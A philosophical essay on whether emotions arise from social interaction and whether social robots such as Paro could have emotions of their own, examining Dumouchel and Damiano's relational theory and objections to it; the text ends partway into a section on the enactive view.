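# Whether emotions arise from interaction, and whether social robots could have emotions of their own

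## What it means to ask whether a robot has emotions of its own

Most people take an emotion, such as fear, joy or anger, to be a state inside one person, who may show it or hide it. Some philosophers think an emotion consists partly, or even wholly, in an exchange between two agents. The disagreement matters for robots that keep people company, because these robots obviously take part in exchanges, but it is much less obvious that anything inside them should be called an emotion.

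In *Of Objects and Affect*, the philosopher Dumouchel (2017) introduces Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, as a substitute for pet therapy in retirement homes and hospitals. A care-home resident might sit with Paro on her lap and stroke its back. It coos and turns its head towards her, and she smiles, says a few words to it and keeps stroking. There seems to be an emotion in this scene. It might be only in her, or there might be a second one in the seal. It might also lie in the interaction itself, in which case someone who looked only inside the woman, or only inside the machine, would miss part of it.

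Paro is a social robot, meaning its designers intend it to interact with people as a partner or companion. Damiano and Dumouchel write in *Artificial Empathy* that present-day social robotics aims to build robots that can interact with people based on emotional exchanges.

### Emotion, feeling, mood and expression

In *What are emotions?*, the psychologist Scherer (2005) lists five components of emotion and assigns each a function. Suppose a loose dog comes barking at a jogger. Her appraisal of the dog as dangerous evaluates the event. Bodily changes, here a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure, regulate the system. Her readiness to bolt is an action tendency, which prepares and directs what she does. Her widened eyes and cry are expression, which communicates her reaction and intention. The unpleasant feeling monitors her own state and her dealings with her surroundings. The Stanford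 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), which uses the example of a hiker's fear of a grizzly bear, adds a mental component, the narrowing of the hiker's attention to the bear.

(The phrase "fear of dogs" can also describe someone who is not afraid at the moment but tends to be when a dog is near. That is a disposition. The dispute about robots mostly concerns episodes, like the runner's.)

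An emotion usually combines evaluation, bodily change, readiness to act, expression and feeling, but theorists have never agreed on which of these an emotion can lack. Philosophers call this the problem of parts. Scherer mentions a review that had counted more than a hundred scientific definitions of emotion by 1981. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni hold that to fear a dog is to feel one's body ready to reduce what the dog can do to one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science objects that a person might be ready to act the same way toward a slimy dog out of disgust, or toward a fragile one out of pity. In that case, the felt readiness is fear only if the person also represents the dog as dangerous.

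A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion. Everyday English uses the two words interchangeably, which Scherer thinks has done real damage. In his view, when William James asked in 1884 what an emotion is, James "really meant" what a feeling is, and a century of argument followed. Distinguishing the two allows for emotions that nobody feels, and whether such emotions exist matters a great deal for robots. Some psychologists accept that they do. A textbook definition cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on affect and mood allows emotions to be subconscious, though the entry warns that parts of that definition are controversial.

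Moods are weaker than emotions and last longer. According to Scherer, moods may last for hours or days and often have no apparent cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* says that emotions last seconds or minutes and are about something. The care-home resident could be gloomy all week and still enjoy the seal for five minutes.

Affective expression is the face, voice, posture or movement by which an agent shows, or seems to show, an emotion. Paro's coo is an affective expression whether or not there is an emotion behind it. The words "seems to" are useful for people too, because the psychologist Alan Fridlund has argued that human facial expressions signal what someone is about to do, or wants others to do, and don't automatically reveal an inner state.

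### Theories that place the emotion inside one individual

James held that an emotion is a bodily feeling. The runner sees the dog, her body reacts at once, and her awareness of that reaction is the fear. This reverses the common-sense view that she trembles because she is afraid. Walter Cannon objected in 1929 that the visceral changes in fear and anger are too alike for anyone to tell the two emotions apart by them, and later research has not fully settled the matter. James's theory also has trouble explaining why the runner is afraid of the dog and not of her own heartbeat. Jesse Prinz addressed this problem in 2004 by arguing that the perception of a racing heart can represent danger because it has the function of indicating danger. On James's original version, a robot without conscious awareness of its body has no emotions.

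Appraisal theorists begin from the fact that one event can produce different emotions in different people. One worker is furious to be laid off, while another is delighted. On this view, the two differ in their appraisal, the process by which someone works out what a situation means for them. Magda Arnold, who introduced the idea in 1960, proposed three dimensions of appraisal: whether the thing is good or bad, whether it is present or absent, and whether it is easy to attain or avoid. Fear comes from appraising something as bad, not here yet but possible, and hard to avoid. Richard Lazarus later proposed six dimensions, and Scherer and his colleagues sixteen. These are theories of how emotions arise and differ, and someone could combine them with almost any view of what an emotion is. Critics add that much of the evidence comes from self-reports, which may only show which emotions people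 think suit which situations. Still, appraisal looks like something a program could do. Rainer Reisenzein's version, which has attracted interest among computer scientists who work on emotion, needs only a mechanism that compares new beliefs with old beliefs and with desires. If a supporter wanted her candidate to win but expected her to lose, news of a win clashes with her old belief, which registers as surprise, and matches her desire, which registers as pleasure.

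The third theory traces emotions to affect programs, inherited routines that, when triggered, produce simultaneous changes in face, voice, heart rate, memory and readiness to act within a fraction of a second. Silvan Tomkins proposed nine basic affects, and Paul Ekman argued for six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The main evidence is that observers in dozens of countries largely agree when they match photographs of faces to emotion words. Critics point out that a short list of words inflates agreement and that the faces are often actors' poses. I think the more serious weakness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies, is that nobody has convincingly shown that each emotion brings its own distinctive package of responses. The philosopher Paul Griffiths accepts affect programs for only some emotions and puts others in separate classes,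 one of them socially constructed. Whether emotions arise from interaction may therefore have different answers for different emotions, such as panic and guilt.

In all three theories another creature can set an emotion off. The emotion itself happens in whoever has it.

### Causing an emotion, making it possible, and being part of it

People who say that emotions "come from" interaction may be making any of three claims, only one of which conflicts with the theories just described.

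The mildest claim, which nobody disputes, is that interaction causes emotions. For example, an employee gets angry when a colleague belittles him in a meeting, and he may still be angry in the car home, when the colleague is miles away.

A stronger claim is that interaction is an enabling condition of certain emotions, meaning that a creature could not develop them without it. A man may feel guilty when he is alone, about something no one will ever find out, but perhaps he could not feel guilt at all if people had not scolded and forgiven him as a child. Ronald de Sousa similarly proposes that small children learn emotions from "paradigm scenarios", which are typical situations together with the normal responses to them. *Emotions in the Wild* (Griffiths and Scarantino, 2009) distinguishes the environment's support for a particular emotion as it unfolds from its support, over a longer time,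 for acquiring a whole repertoire of emotions.

The claim that does conflict with individualist theories is about constitution, or being part of what a thing is. In a conversation, for example, the other speaker's words are part of the conversation as well as a cause of what I say. (Being taller than someone is similar in that it is a relational property, which a thing can have only in relation to something else.) In *The Situated Perspective on Emotions*, Stephan and Walter's example for emotion is a quarrel among friends. Nobody knows at the start how it will go, each party's signals shape the other's response from moment to moment, and no single person is the centre of the process. They contrast this with furnishing a flat so that it feels comfortable. The furniture affects how its owner feels, and such supports may even be indispensable, but the emotion does not extend beyond the owner's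 body.

We can distinguish these claims by asking what happens when the interaction stops. If the interaction only caused the emotion, the emotion can continue. If interaction was needed for development, an adult can have the emotion while completely alone. If the interaction was part of the emotion, at least part of the emotion ends with it, and people who are frightened while alone are a serious problem for this view.

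In practice, it is hard to tell whether an interaction is part of an emotion or only a cause of it. When one friend raises an eyebrow and the other gets angry half a second later, the eyebrow could be part of the anger or just a very quick cause, and watching more closely may not tell us which. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish contextual, enabling and constitutive roles for interaction in people's understanding of one another. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that this scheme does not separate the roles clearly. Being a cause also doesn't rule out being a part. Lazarus held that appraisal is both a cause and a part of emotion, though others dispute this. So an experiment in which company changes people's emotions is evidence that interaction is a cause, but it takes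 a further argument to show that interaction is part of the emotion.

It also matters what "social" means. In *Social Construction of Emotions 3.0*, Eickers and Prinz (2026) use Sally Haslanger's distinction between things that social factors cause or shape and things that are defined in terms of social factors. They note that most theorists who call emotions social constructions are making the causal claim. They add that someone who thinks emotions are innate could still agree that shame is social by definition. Shame might always concern how one stands with others, yet a person could feel it fully while alone.

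### Four things "the robot has an emotion" can mean

If the resident tells a nurse that Paro is happy, the resident has attributed an emotion to Paro, which is a fact about the resident. Someone who reports that robots "have" emotions may mean only that people readily talk and think about robots as if they had emotions.

The claim may instead be that the robot takes part in an emotional exchange, in which the seal's movements affect the woman and hers affect the seal. *Living with Robots*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Dumouchel and Damiano's book of the same name, describes human emotions as involving feedback loops between social agents, into which a designer can insert an artificial agent. A frightened person's fear may grow or fade depending on whether others mirror it, offer reassurance or laugh.

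A robot has an emotion in the functional sense if it has an internal state that works as an emotion does. Events relevant to the robot's goals cause this state, which lasts for a while and changes what the robot does next. The last sense is feeling, which the robot has only if there is something it is like to be in that state.

A robot could have emotions in one of these senses but not the others. Gros (2010), in *Cognition and Emotion*, grants that engineers can build a robot whose face observers will read as emotional, but denies that this is a true synthetic emotion, which must help control behaviour. A robot could also have an emotion that helps control its behaviour but that nobody attributes to it. For example, a search-and-rescue robot might have a fear mechanism that makes it weigh its own survival against the search, and it could use that mechanism while alone under a collapsed building,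 with no one to observe it or exchange expressions with it.

Function without feeling is the more disputed combination. Hamilton (2014), in *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions*, argues that two MIT robots, Kismet and Leonardo, lack feelings but have emotions, because they appraise events in relation to their needs and goals, and the appraisals dispose them to certain actions and expressions. John Searle's objection to such claims is that a model of a rainstorm gets nobody wet. Hamilton answers that neurons work mechanically too, so being mechanical can't disqualify the robots. That seems right, but it would not show that the robots feel anything, and Hamilton does not claim that they do. Gros likewise leaves open whether the functional properties of emotion are enough to explain emotional experience.

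Even specialists can confuse feeling with emotion. In Robohub's *Your robot doggie could really be pleased to see you* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield gave up his distinction between robots that behave as if they have feelings and robots that really have them. He reasoned that an aircraft imitates a bird and really flies. A colleague then told him that he was confusing feeling with emotion, and he admitted to using "feelings" loosely. The comparison with flight works well for function, since flying is something a thing does, but a sceptic would deny that the same is true of feeling.

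Which of the four counts as having an emotion depends on one's theory of emotion. If James was right, Kismet has no emotions, however well its internal states guide its behavior. The words "of its own" most naturally refer to function or feeling, because a robot could have either while alone. Dumouchel and Damiano reject this framing. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Living with Robots*, they hold that emotions are "interactive, distributed phenomena" involving two or more agents, and that it is a confusion to ask what architecture a robot would need to have real ones.

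## Dumouchel and Damiano's argument that emotions are moments in an exchange

Dumouchel and Damiano think nothing inside a single agent, human or robot, is enough to make an emotion, so they call it a confusion to ask what would give a robot real emotions. Their argument begins with how two people come to want anything from each other.

Suppose Anna and Ben are new neighbours with a rotten fence between their gardens. They could replace it together, quarrel over who should pay, or let it fall down. Which of these Anna wants depends on how well she and Ben get on, not just on the price of timber. She might enjoy spending an afternoon building a fence with him if they get on, but pay double to avoid it if they don't. In *Emotions in Relation*, Damiano and Dumouchel (2020) base their theory of emotion on this kind of dependence. Their argument has roughly six steps.

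1. People gain and lose mainly through their dealings with one another, and much less through solitary dealings with nature. The material facts of a situation therefore leave people's interests partly open. What Anna prefers depends on what Ben prefers, and the reverse.
2. Something has to close this gap before the two can cooperate, compete or ignore each other.
3. Affective expression closes it. Anna's tone and posture partly determine Ben's disposition towards her, his partly determine hers, and the process settles both dispositions at once. This is affective coordination.
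4. An emotion is a moment in this continuous process that becomes salient, meaning that it stands out from the rest.
5. What makes something an emotion is therefore a feature of a process between at least two agents, and no state of one person's mind or body can do the job. Being sad is a relational property, like being taller than someone.
6. Expression therefore comes before emotion. Common sense treats a smile as the effect of an emotion, whereas on this theory the emotion is an effect of two agents' expressions acting on each other.

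### From open interests to salient moments

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, normally takes the players' interests as given. Damiano and Dumouchel object that its models of coordination assume people with overlapping interests will work together, and so leave out the question of who each person wants to play with.

Dumouchel had made a similar complaint before he wrote about robots. The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions evolved to stop people going back on their threats and promises. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) agreed that Frank had noticed something real, but rejected both his mathematics and his assumption that emotions are inner states. They argued that emotions are social signals, coded in conventions that evolved within a culture, and that something outside the individual determines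 which emotion a signal is. On their account, people use these signals to settle which game they are playing.

On this account emotions can secure commitment in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Some invented payoffs show the difference. Say Anna gets 3 from working on the fence if Ben turns up to help, 0 if he doesn't, and 2 from staying indoors. Working on the fence is then worth it only if she thinks the chance of his turning up is above two-thirds, so a warm greeting that raises her estimate from a half to three-quarters changes what she should do. In a prisoner's dilemma she would do better by letting Ben down whether or not he turned up, and his warmth gives her no reason to keep her word. (The greeting helps her in the assurance game only if it is some guide to what Ben will do. A critic will ask what it is about Ben that it is a guide to.)

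Damiano and Dumouchel hold that Anna warms to Ben without deciding to, and that people are mostly unaware of how their gestures and tones affect others. They also give a logical reason why forming an attitude can't require an intention to form it. If Anna had to intend to form an attitude towards Ben, that intention would already be an attitude towards him, which she would first have to intend to form, and so on without end.

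A moment in the process can become salient in several ways. Anna and Ben may reach a fixed point, a pair of attitudes that no longer shifts, such as an easy liking. An attitude may suddenly reverse, as when Ben jokes about Anna's dead husband and she goes cold. Or uncertainty may persist, so that weeks later she still can't tell whether he is mocking her. The other person need not cause the emotion or be its target. Anna may be sad because she has lost her job, and on this theory her sadness is still an emotion if it stands out in her interaction with Ben.

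The comparison with height explains how an emotion can belong to one person and still depend on two, but it also invites an objection. John is taller than Louise because he is 185 cm and she is 170 cm, and each has that height independently of the other. If sadness works the same way, each person has some condition of their own from which the relation follows, and an individualist will say that this condition is the emotion. A relation like owing money would have suited Damiano and Dumouchel's argument better, since nobody can work out who owes whom by examining the two people separately.

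An individualist can accept the first three steps. Appraisal theorists, for example, can easily agree that Ben's manner changes how Anna sees him and the fence. The disagreement starts with the claim that an emotion is a salient moment in the process. Damiano and Dumouchel offer this claim as a proposal and admit that it does not match ordinary usage. It excludes some of what people call emotions and includes some moments that have no everyday name.

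They count this as a strength. In their view, researchers have failed to agree on a definition of emotion, or even on a list of basic emotions, because they trust the everyday word. Everyday ideas about emotion, they argue, are no more likely to be scientific than everyday ideas about physics. The parallel is only partly persuasive. Physicists were justified in rejecting common sense about falling bodies because they could predict how bodies fall, whereas the case for the relational definition rests on problems with the alternatives and on its fit with social robotics. And if Griffiths is right that the everyday word covers several different kinds of thing, researchers would disagree about its definition even if all of those kinds were inside the individual.

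### A worked example

Damiano and Dumouchel give no equations, and the small model below is not theirs. It uses invented numbers to illustrate what mutual influence involves and what it leaves out.

Let warmth be a number, negative for cold and positive for warm, and suppose that each neighbour's warmth is a default plus half of the warmth the other shows:

A = −0.1 + 0.5 × B

B = 0.4 + 0.5 × A

Anna (A) is slightly cold by default, at −0.1, and Ben (B) is friendly, at 0.4. Each adds half of the other's current attitude to their own default. If Ben opens at 0.4, Anna moves to −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.10. Ben then moves to 0.45, Anna to about 0.13 and Ben to about 0.46, with the changes shrinking until both settle. Substituting one equation into the other gives A = 0.1 + 0.25 × A, so Anna settles at about 0.13 and Ben at about 0.47. Anna has become warm, though she would have been cold to a neighbour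 who showed her nothing. Someone who knew only her default would have predicted the wrong attitude, which is the sort of thing Damiano and Dumouchel mean when they say that interests are open until people meet.

If Ben is replaced by a robot whose display stays at 0.4 whatever Anna does, she settles at 0.10, the level she reached after Ben's first smile, because the exchange stops after one step. With Ben she settled only slightly higher, at 0.13, and a robot fixed at 0.47 would bring her to 0.13 too. A researcher who measured only how warmly people behave towards a robot could therefore barely tell, or could not tell at all, whether people also influenced the robot.

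It helps to disturb the system and watch the partner. Suppose bad news lowers Anna's default from −0.1 to −0.4.

| Partner | Anna before | Anna after | Partner before | Partner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who responds | 0.13 | −0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Robot fixed at 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Anna's warmth falls by 0.4 with Ben and by 0.3 with the robot, because Ben also cools and this cools her further. With real people, ordinary variation could easily hide a difference of that size. Ben and the robot are much easier to tell apart, since Ben's warmth drops by 0.2 and the robot's doesn't change.

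A robot that sensed Anna's warmth and followed Ben's equation would match him perfectly, using one line of arithmetic. But Damiano and Dumouchel require more than matching displays. In affective coordination, expressions change what the agents are disposed to do, so the number the robot computes would have to affect how it later treats Anna. A fairly simple machine could still meet that requirement.

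The model also depends on properties of each person. If both defaults are zero, the equations become A = 0.5 × B and B = 0.5 × A, and the only solution is zero for both people. The two 0.5s are also individual properties, since they measure how responsive each person is.

Dumouchel has described a case that suits his theory better. In *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel* (Huby and Ervas, 2025), he says that whether he likes someone depends, especially at the beginning, on whether she likes him, and vice versa. That alone leaves the outcome undecided, and the interaction settles it. The model reproduces this if the defaults are zero and both 0.5s become 1. Any two equal numbers then satisfy the equations. If Ben happens to smile first, at 0.3, they both stay at 0.3, and if he scowls first, at −0.3, they both stay at −0.3. Nothing about either of them beforehand determines which result occurs.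 Still, each must be disposed to return what they receive, and something has to explain why Ben smiled.

No version of the model shows that Anna's warmth is partly made of Ben's, because the equations are equally compatible with two individual emotions that keep changing each other.

### Replacing the question about robots

According to Damiano and Dumouchel, anyone who asks "Can robots have emotions?" is treating emotion as a property in two senses. It is a feature that some agents have and others lack, and it is a private possession. When the question is understood this way, they answer "probably not". They then ask instead whether robots can affectively coordinate with humans, and answer yes. Damiano (2023) gives the same answer about "meaningful" coordination in *Emotions in (Human-Robot) Relation*.

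Dumouchel and Damiano think social roboticists had been asking the second question all along without putting it into words. From about 2007, the two spent nearly two years visiting robotics laboratories across Japan. Dumouchel recalls that the engineers cited well-established psychological theories of emotion which, in his view, were completely at odds with the robots they were building. The engineers weren't much attached to the theories because they cared whether their machines worked. This is decent evidence about the engineers' priorities, but it doesn't favour the relational theory, because people who can build a working robot without one theory of emotion can presumably build it without the other.

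Damiano and Dumouchel call the new question empirical because researchers can start testing it before anyone has settled what an emotion is. It has no general answer, so researchers have to ask it again for each machine and setting.

Damiano and Dumouchel use two criteria to assess a robot as a model of emotional life. A robot is phenomenologically relevant if it reproduces the behaviour of whatever it models, by any means, and organisationally relevant if it reproduces the mechanism behind that behaviour. Someone who takes emotions to be individual will look for the mechanism inside the robot, and will find little or none of it in Paro or in Keepon, another expressive robot. Damiano and Dumouchel look for it in the exchange of expressions, which many present-day robots can partly sustain. So the same robot has almost no organisational relevance if emotions are individual, but has some if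 they arise in the exchange.

Evidence that a woman and a robot adjust to each other does not show that the adjustment is part of an emotion, so the theoretical question remains open. *Vivere con i robot*, Bianchini and Datteri's (2020) review of the book's Italian edition, likewise lists the experimental methods and the assumptions about what emotions are among the unresolved issues.

The fixed-display robot illustrates a further, practical difficulty. Damiano and Dumouchel write that many robots draw their users into exchanges that change the users' dispositions to act, and "sometimes also" those of the robots, with a footnote saying that this depends on the machine. Where the robot's disposition does not change, it is hard to see why the process is reciprocal. They cannot appeal to how sociable users find the robot, because they themselves criticise that measure for locating sociability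 in the user's perception rather than in the pair. The reviewer for The Philosophers' Magazine reads their book as requiring that a robot, unlike an automatic door-opener, be able to start an exchange as well as respond, and that human expressions affect how the exchange continues. Some roboticists design for this two-way influence, and one can at least check whether it happens in their machines.

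Damiano and Dumouchel also have an ethical reason for changing the question. They prefer to examine each robot and its effects case by case, an approach they call synthetic ethics. People who decide that robots lack emotions often conclude instead that every robot with an expressive face is a deception.

### Feigned emotion

In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (2018), Damiano and Dumouchel discuss the charge that social robots deceive people. They take it chiefly from Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children and elderly people respond to these robots. Turkle allows that simulated thinking may be thinking, but holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling". Damiano and Dumouchel object to the contrast between authentic and simulated emotion on which the charge rests. In *Living with Robots* (2017), they had already asked why the internal aspects of an emotion should be true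 and the external ones false, and remarked that nobody seemed to have asked this before.

The philosopher Craig DeLancey, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that any work of literature has not raised the problem of feigned emotion, and alludes to Hamlet's line about a man who can smile and be a villain. He says that everyone has feigned an emotion at some time, and that people pay others to do it. We recognise a feigned emotion because the display does not fit what the person feels, or what she usually does when she expresses herself honestly.

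Dumouchel's answer to this kind of objection is that sincerity is just consistency. The answer predates the book. It is the title of an earlier article, *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (Ross and Dumouchel 2004), and *Emotions in Relation* repeats it in almost the same words. A sincere emotion is a fixed point in a relationship. Damiano and Dumouchel also use the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "projectible", which describes descriptions that people can safely extend from past cases to new ones. On this view, when Anna asks whether Ben's friendliness is sincere, she is in effect asking whether she can count on it tomorrow, and she needs no access to anything hidden inside him.

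The answer handles many cases, including one of DeLancey's. He gets daily calls from "Stacey", a program that pretends to drop the phone, laughs nervously, apologises and then tries to sell him a holiday. Stacey is consistent in the sense that the laugh comes every time. But a person's nervous laugh usually goes with some concern for the listener, while Stacey's goes only with the sales pitch. If consistency means that a display fits the rest of an agent's conduct, the program fails the test. DeLancey's account of how people detect feigning relies partly on the same kind of evidence.

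A lifelong pretence is harder for Dumouchel to explain. A care worker might dislike one resident but treat her kindly every day for ten years, until the resident dies. Their relationship contains no inconsistency. Dumouchel could widen the test to include what the care worker says at home, but if she never tells anyone about her dislike, only her feelings conflict with her display. DeLancey would say that her affection was feigned, and most people would agree with him. Dumouchel has to deny that it was feigned, because his account includes no inner affection for her display to imitate.

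Consistency doesn't seem necessary for sincerity either. A patient man who loses his temper only once, for two minutes, is still sincerely angry. His outburst may count as a salient moment because it is a sudden reversal, but it isn't a fixed point for anyone and predicts very little about him.

Consistency is therefore better understood as evidence of sincerity than as sincerity itself. This does not refute the whole theory, because Turkle's remark is about feeling. Damiano and Dumouchel could grant that robots feel nothing and still maintain that robots influence people, and sometimes respond to them, through expression.

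### Recognising another person's anger

DeLancey's other objection concerns how one person reacts to another. In *Living with Robots*, Dumouchel and Damiano deny that emotional interaction begins with correctly identifying the other person's emotion. They say that a person can respond to anger with fear, shame, anger or even laughter, and that none of these responses is in itself incorrect.

DeLancey agrees that a reaction is neither true nor false, but thinks this misses the point. If Tom is angry and Steve becomes afraid, Steve is afraid because he has registered, perhaps unconsciously, that Tom is angry. Whether his fear is reasonable depends on whether he is entitled to think that Tom is angry. If Tom is only squinting into the sun, Steve has made a mistake, and it is hard to describe that mistake without saying that Tom is not angry. DeLancey adds that before any interaction starts,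 people judge others' moods to decide whom to approach, which raises the larger problem of emotions people have when alone.

The book also appeals to mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Dumouchel and Damiano think these cells suggest that an emotion links two agents automatically. DeLancey thinks they suggest the opposite, because on this description one agent has an emotion, and the other's brain detects it and produces a sympathetic reaction.

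A defender of the relational theory can reply that Tom's state may not be definite until Steve responds. In the 2025 interview, Dumouchel says that affective dispositions are not fully defined until they show up in how others respond to us. Tom might come in scowling and slam a cupboard. If Steve laughs, Tom may laugh too, and the scowl turns out to have been the start of a joke between them. If Steve shouts, the two have a row. In some such cases, it is quite believable that there was no fact about whether Tom was angry or merely irritable when he slammed the cupboard. This is much less believable if he had spent the morning planning revenge. Nor can Steve's reaction make it true that Tom was already angry when he squinted. The reply therefore works only for emotions that are not yet definite when the other person arrives.

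### Dumouchel on what robots lack

Dumouchel goes further in the interview than in the earlier articles, telling Huby and Ervas that emotions "as commonly defined, don't truly exist". Psychologists treat an emotion as a state with a beginning and an end that is private to one person. He thinks people have continuous dispositions that they express all the time, and that these become "emotions" only when someone labels them. The labels vary between cultures and can be vague even within one. "Upset", for instance, can mean anything from angry to sad.

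He also says that robots don't have emotions and can only simulate empathy. A programmer, he says, can make a robot react to someone's emotional cues, but can't program an emotion such as anger as if it were a specific state.

Five years earlier, he and Damiano had called social robots "emotional agents". They granted that these robots' exchanges with people are narrow and rigid, but insisted that they are authentic. They also distinguished the robots from stuffed toys and comfort food, which merely regulate people's emotions. The simplest explanation for Dumouchel's apparent change of mind is that he was later answering a different question. Huby and Ervas had told him that robots cannot experience emotions or feelings, and he replied in their terms, just as the 2020 article's answer to the question in its ordinary sense is "probably not". An emotional agent is one that takes part in affective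 coordination, which it could do without having an emotion as psychologists define it.

That explanation only half works. If emotions as commonly defined don't exist, people don't have them either, and to say that robots lack them marks no difference between robots and people. Dumouchel clearly intends a difference, because he says that robots don't get angry and don't have conflicting emotions as humans do. If the difference is that people feel something, a private experience matters to having an emotion after all. If it is that people's exchanges are richer, the difference is one of degree, and he should have said that robots have fewer and cruder emotions. (People speak more loosely in interviews than in articles, so it would be unfair to hang too much on one sentence.)

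The comparison with height suggests a better way to reconcile the statements. A relation can give its two parties different properties, as when John is taller and Louise shorter, and Dumouchel himself says that a person may like someone who does not like her back. Anna's fondness for a robot could then be a salient moment in their exchange and still belong to her alone. The robot would take part in the emotion by contributing expressions, without being fond of anyone itself.

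This would also help with an objection DeLancey raises about toys. *Living with Robots* compares life with emotive robots to our relationships with pets and to a child's relationship with a stuffed animal. DeLancey argues that if a dog's having an emotion just means that it is in such a relationship, and if having emotions is enough to earn a dog some moral respect, then we owe the stuffed animal some respect too. The conclusion does not follow if the toy is in the relationship but only the child has the emotion.

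But Dumouchel and Damiano would then have to explain why Anna is the one who has the fondness. The exchange alone can't explain this, because she and the robot both take part in it. The explanation must be something about Anna, perhaps what she feels or what she is ready to do for the robot, so having an emotion depends partly on an individual's own state.

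## Other theories that place emotion partly in social interaction

Dumouchel and Damiano's theory has difficulty because it leaves the individual so little to contribute. Other theorists also give interaction a part in emotion, but most place more of the emotion inside the person. Constructionists think social rules shape people's emotions. Defenders of the situated view think an emotion is often a move in a social exchange. Enactivists think an interaction can be part of how two people understand each other. Defenders of the extended view think a musician's saxophone, or even another person, can be part of someone's emotion. These views are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, though each has cautious and bold defenders.

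### Social rules and emotional roles

In *Emotions in the Wild*, Griffiths and Scarantino use an example from the psychologists Parkinson, Fischer and Manstead. People expect guests at an American wedding to be happy for the couple and to look happy. Music, ritual and setting help guests feel the right emotion on the day. Guests have also learned over many years when to be happy, how such occasions normally unfold and what emotions are good for.

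Constructionists think influences of this kind are fundamental to emotion. The psychologist James Averill described an emotion as a temporary social role, which includes the person's own appraisal of the situation. On this view, being angry comes with permissions and obligations, much as being a host does. A host may decide when dinner starts but has to offer people drinks, and an angry man may raise his voice but more or less has to stop once he gets a proper apology. Averill also rejected what he and a colleague called the myth of the emotional artichoke. Krueger and Szanto, in *Extended Emotions*, describe it as the belief that someone could peel away the social and cultural layers of an emotion and reach a nonsocial core of experience.

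The cultural psychologist Batja Mesquita distinguishes between understanding emotions as mental states inside a person and understanding them as acts between people, and thinks that Western cultures are unusual in focusing on the inner state. A father who sees his teenage daughter's shame as an inner state may ask her how she feels, while one who sees it as an act will care more about whether she lowers her eyes and defers to him. A girl who learns to treat shame as an act will practise the act, and this may well change what she notices and does when she is ashamed. A sceptic could object that people can disagree about what an emotion is and still have the same emotion, as they can with a fever, but the effect of practice makes that comparison weaker for shame.

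Eickers and Prinz observed that most constructionists are making a causal claim. Averill's claim is stronger because he treats an emotion as a role, and a role is social by definition. But a role, like shame, doesn't require company. A night watchman is still a night watchman when the building is empty, and a man could be angry in Averill's sense while alone.

Anger at a jammed door is harder for constructionists to explain. The door has not wronged anyone, so this anger breaks the rule that an angry person should have a grievance. Parkinson and his colleagues conclude that people don't first learn to get angry by following cultural rules. They think culture adds its concepts and rules to a repertoire that infants already have, so the two can conflict. Someone angry at the door may look for a person to blame, perhaps whoever last painted the frame, so that the anger fits the rule.

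### Emotions as moves in a social transaction

Suppose Nora's husband Paul accepts a dinner invitation without asking her, and she sulks. She won't talk about the dinner and refuses the tea he brings her, although she wants it. Appraisal theorists can classify her sulk as anger, but Griffiths and Scarantino think appraisal theory can't explain the form it takes. It would need an extra theory to explain why she turns down things she wants, and a theory of self-deception, because many people who sulk don't sincerely believe that anyone has wronged them.

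Griffiths and Scarantino treat sulking as a way of seeking a better deal in a relationship. They compare it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Nora keeps sulking until Paul makes a concession, though this does them both some harm. She has to assess whether treating the invitation as a slight will give her leverage. Griffiths and Scarantino think a fairly simple mental mechanism could do this, without any plotting on her part.

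They support the general idea with several findings. Stein, Trabasso and Liwag (1993) asked people to describe times they had become angry, and found that the prospect of compensation helped determine whether a loss made someone angry or sad. This makes sense if anger is a way of getting something back, but would be puzzling if anger were simply the recognition of a wrong. An appraisal theorist could fairly reply that the prospect of compensation may just be one more thing the angry person appraises, since Arnold's dimensions of appraisal already included how easy a thing is to attain.

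Leary, Landel and Patton (1996) provide stronger evidence from an experiment on embarrassment. They had people record a karaoke-style performance of a notoriously embarrassing love song. Afterwards, the singers were less embarrassed if they had reason to believe that the experimenter knew how embarrassed they were. The researchers took this to mean that embarrassment is a signal. Singers need the audience to know that they also have a low opinion of the song, and can stop signalling once the audience knows. Alternatively, the singers may have worried less about what the experimenter thought of them once they learned that he knew. On either interpretation, what the singers believed about another person's knowledge changed how embarrassed they were.

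Guilt does not always follow a judgement of wrongdoing either. In an unpublished master's thesis from 1988, Kroon found that only 28% of people who reported guilt thought they had played a part in causing the event. Parkinson documented people who felt guilty because someone close to them had accused them unfairly. If guilt is a means of repairing relationships, there can be as much need for it after an unfair accusation as after a fair one.

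A marital quarrel illustrates a bolder part of the view. Many quarrels start with something small, such as an unpaid bill, and both partners are soon aroused and intent on each other. Griffiths and Scarantino think it may not yet be settled which emotion either of them has. He may become angry if she sneers, or afraid of losing her if she goes quiet. If he does become angry, the appraisal that makes his state anger comes partway through the episode. They compare this to the ethologist Robert Hinde's observation that birds often flee after threatening a rival. Hinde thought a bird threatens when it is uncertain what to do, and that its next action depends on how the rival responds.

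This is close to the defence of Dumouchel that says Tom's anger is not definite until Steve reacts to it. But Griffiths and Scarantino say this happens only sometimes, and they also accept that there are affect programs. A young man who feels a poke in the back while queuing may whirl round, teeth bared, before he knows who did it. What happens next depends on whether the culprit apologises or squares up to him. Griffiths and Scarantino also accept that their approach does not help explain some of the states people call emotions.

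They treat other people's signals as causes of emotion and culture as an enabling condition, but don't claim that either is part of the emotion itself. They take no position on whether an emotion ever literally extends into its surroundings, and regard such disputes as largely semantic.

### The enactive view

Two strangers meet in a narrow corridor. They both step to the same side, then both step to the other, and do it again before one of them laughs and stands still. Neither wanted this to happen, and it would be hard to explain by studying only one of them.

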